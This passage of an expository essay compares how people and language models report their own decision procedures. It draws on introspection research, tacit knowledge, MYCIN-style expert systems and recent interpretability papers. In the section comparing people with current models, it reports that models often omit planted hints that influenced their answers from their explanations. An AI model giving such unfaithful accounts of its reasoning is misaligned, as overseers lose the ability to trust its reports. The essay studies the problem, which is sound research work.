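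Plunkett and colleagues used a similar design for language models. Before any training in self-report, their models' correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.54 across planted preferences and their own. All of these are below the human averages, but the experiments differ in ways that affect the numbers:

- Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person and then averaged them, so anyone who used one attribute and said so scored close to 1. Plunkett and colleagues calculated a single correlation across all 100 imaginary decision-makers, and their planted preferences almost never depended on one attribute.
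- People reported their own preferences, which are often similar to other people's. Common sense therefore helped, as the observers' results show, whereas it was useless for the models' randomly planted preferences.
- People had just made 100 choices and could remember some of them. The models reported their scores in separate conversations, with no record of their choices.

In a fairer comparison, people would study Macbeth's condo choices until they could predict them, then report how much he cared about ceiling height. They might still remember particular examples, which the models could not look up.

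### Skills that experts cannot fully describe

Practice can make a decision harder to explain. Ericsson and Simon note that a repeated task tends to become automatic, which leaves fewer intermediate steps to report. An expert may therefore be able to say less about how she decides than a careful beginner can.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge *tacit*. Nisbett and Wilson quote his remark that "we can know more than we can tell", which covers both skills that people cannot describe and fine distinctions that they cannot explain. One of Polanyi's examples was riding a bicycle. To stay upright, a cyclist who starts to tip has to steer into a curve of radius

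r = v² / (g tan θ),

where v is her speed, θ is the angle of tilt and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At a tilt of 5 degrees, this is about 10.5 metres at 3 metres per second and 42 metres at twice that speed. Cyclists roughly obey this rule without knowing it. A program that steers a bicycle could use the formula, but a child learning to ride could not, because she cannot measure the angle and calculate a curve before she falls.

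The developers of expert systems had to turn this kind of knowledge into rules. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections using several hundred rules. In one rule, if the patient had a bloodstream infection, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut, then the bacteria were *Bacteroides* with a certainty of 0.7.

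Specialists do not have such rules ready to dictate, let alone the 0.7. The developers drafted rules from conversations with them, ran the program on real cases, and revised the rules when the specialists disagreed with its conclusions. This was so slow that Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, called it a bottleneck for the whole field. Still, the method worked for MYCIN. In a blind comparison, outside specialists rated its prescriptions for meningitis at least as highly as those of doctors at Stanford.

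MYCIN's rules produced good prescriptions, but they did not necessarily reflect how any specialist thought. Many also lacked a justification. William Clancey, who tried to use MYCIN to teach medical students, pointed to a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The rule omitted the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. A student needs to know this to judge when an infection is dangerous enough to break the rule.

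Psychologists have also compared how experts say they weigh evidence with the importance scores, or *cue weights*, that best predict their judgements. Most of these studies tested clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from personality test scores, or stockbrokers assessing shares from figures such as growth and earnings. Nisbett and Wilson cite a review by Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), who found serious discrepancies wherever a comparison was possible. But they point out that almost every study found some agreement.

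Nisbett and Wilson suspect that the experts were repeating what they had learned in training. A stockbroker's account of his own judgements might then be no more accurate than his guess about another stockbroker's. Morris and colleagues criticise studies of choice from the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes, so someone who used a shortcut and described it accurately could have looked mistaken.

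### Procedures, proofs and textbooks

People are much better at writing instructions for others than these experiments might suggest. Millions of children have learned long addition from a written procedure, and engineers build bridges using formulas from textbooks. These texts are reliable because many people have used, criticised and corrected them, not because their first authors observed their own minds accurately. A cook who writes down a recipe from memory will probably leave something out, and she will discover the omission when a friend tries to follow it.

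People also often learn a procedure in words before they can carry it out. A child who can explain how she carries the 1 learned to add by following those steps, so her explanation and her procedure have the same source. The same is true of the clinical psychologists if they learned explicit rules and applied them. People may therefore describe a decision procedure best when they learned it in words, and worst when they learned it by practice alone, as most neural networks do.

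Mathematicians can write a proof without being able to say how they found it. Nisbett and Wilson quote Henri Poincaré's account of stepping onto a bus and suddenly seeing that two apparently unrelated parts of mathematics used the same transformations. Nothing in his recent thoughts seemed to have led to the idea. He checked it later, and other mathematicians could follow the argument without knowing how the idea came to him.

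The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that people evolved to give reasons mainly to justify themselves and persuade others, not to record how their minds work. On their view, listeners evaluate those reasons before accepting them. If this is right, we would expect people to be lazy when they produce their own arguments and more careful when they judge someone else's.

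*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) supports this prediction, using the trick from the choice blindness experiments. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave their arguments, then were shown one of those arguments as if it were someone else's. Of the people who did not notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to do so if it was wrong. This is good evidence about how people behave, though it cannot settle why reasoning evolved. It also suggests that the same person can easily give a sensible justification for a decision and a poor report of what caused it, because critics can test the justification but usually have no access to the evidence that would refute the report.

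### Comparing people with current models

People and models both describe their decision procedures best when they have to work step by step. A person's intermediate results pass through short-term memory, and a model's can pass through its chain of thought. Researchers can change a number in a model's written working and see whether the answer changes, which is much harder to do with a person's thoughts. Models are also better than people at turning a strategy into a form that another system can run. Astra could write a program that plays Breakout well, while most good human players could not. But this advantage applies to procedures that a model can write down, and there is little evidence that models can describe how they make quick judgements like a person's choice between faces.

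*Causal reports* from both people and models are unreliable, especially when the real influence seems irrelevant. Models often leave planted hints out of their explanations, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that humans do something similar. Asking directly about an influence helps with both. When asked, a third of Nisbett and Wilson's students mentioned the word pairs, and Cheah and colleagues' models could detect influences that their explanations left out.

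The evidence that people know more about their own choices than an observer does is better than the evidence for language models. In Morris and colleagues' studies, participants clearly outperformed observers who had seen all their choices. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the results for models mixed. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that, in the tests it examined, a simple statistical model given only a numerical representation of the input words did as well as the language model itself. Plunkett and colleagues' models may also have reported stored facts about their preferences, much as a person may simply know that she hates small homes.

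Researchers can study this possibility more directly in models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes models that learned to report planted preferences accurately after long training on choices alone. As they learned, the preferences moved to earlier layers, where, the paper suggests, the parts of the network that produce words could use them. Deciding and reporting also relied on more similar parts of the network in models that reported accurately. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted known concepts into models' activations and checked whether their self-reports changed. Some reports reflected the concept, but the models often added details that nobody could verify.

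Models can also learn from correct reports, because researchers can measure the right answers or set them themselves. Morris and colleagues suggest that people might report their decisions more accurately if they learned to pay attention to their choices as they make them, but they did not test this. Their participants' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and none of the measured traits explained the difference.

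People and language models are both good at justification, and a good argument for refusing a loan is equally good from either. If a loan officer tells one applicant that recent movers miss more payments, her colleagues can ask why she approved the next applicant, who moved last week. A language model, by contrast, does not carry its reasons into a new conversation unless someone saves them and supplies them again. A lender could do this, and could also check whether the model's later decisions are consistent with those reasons.
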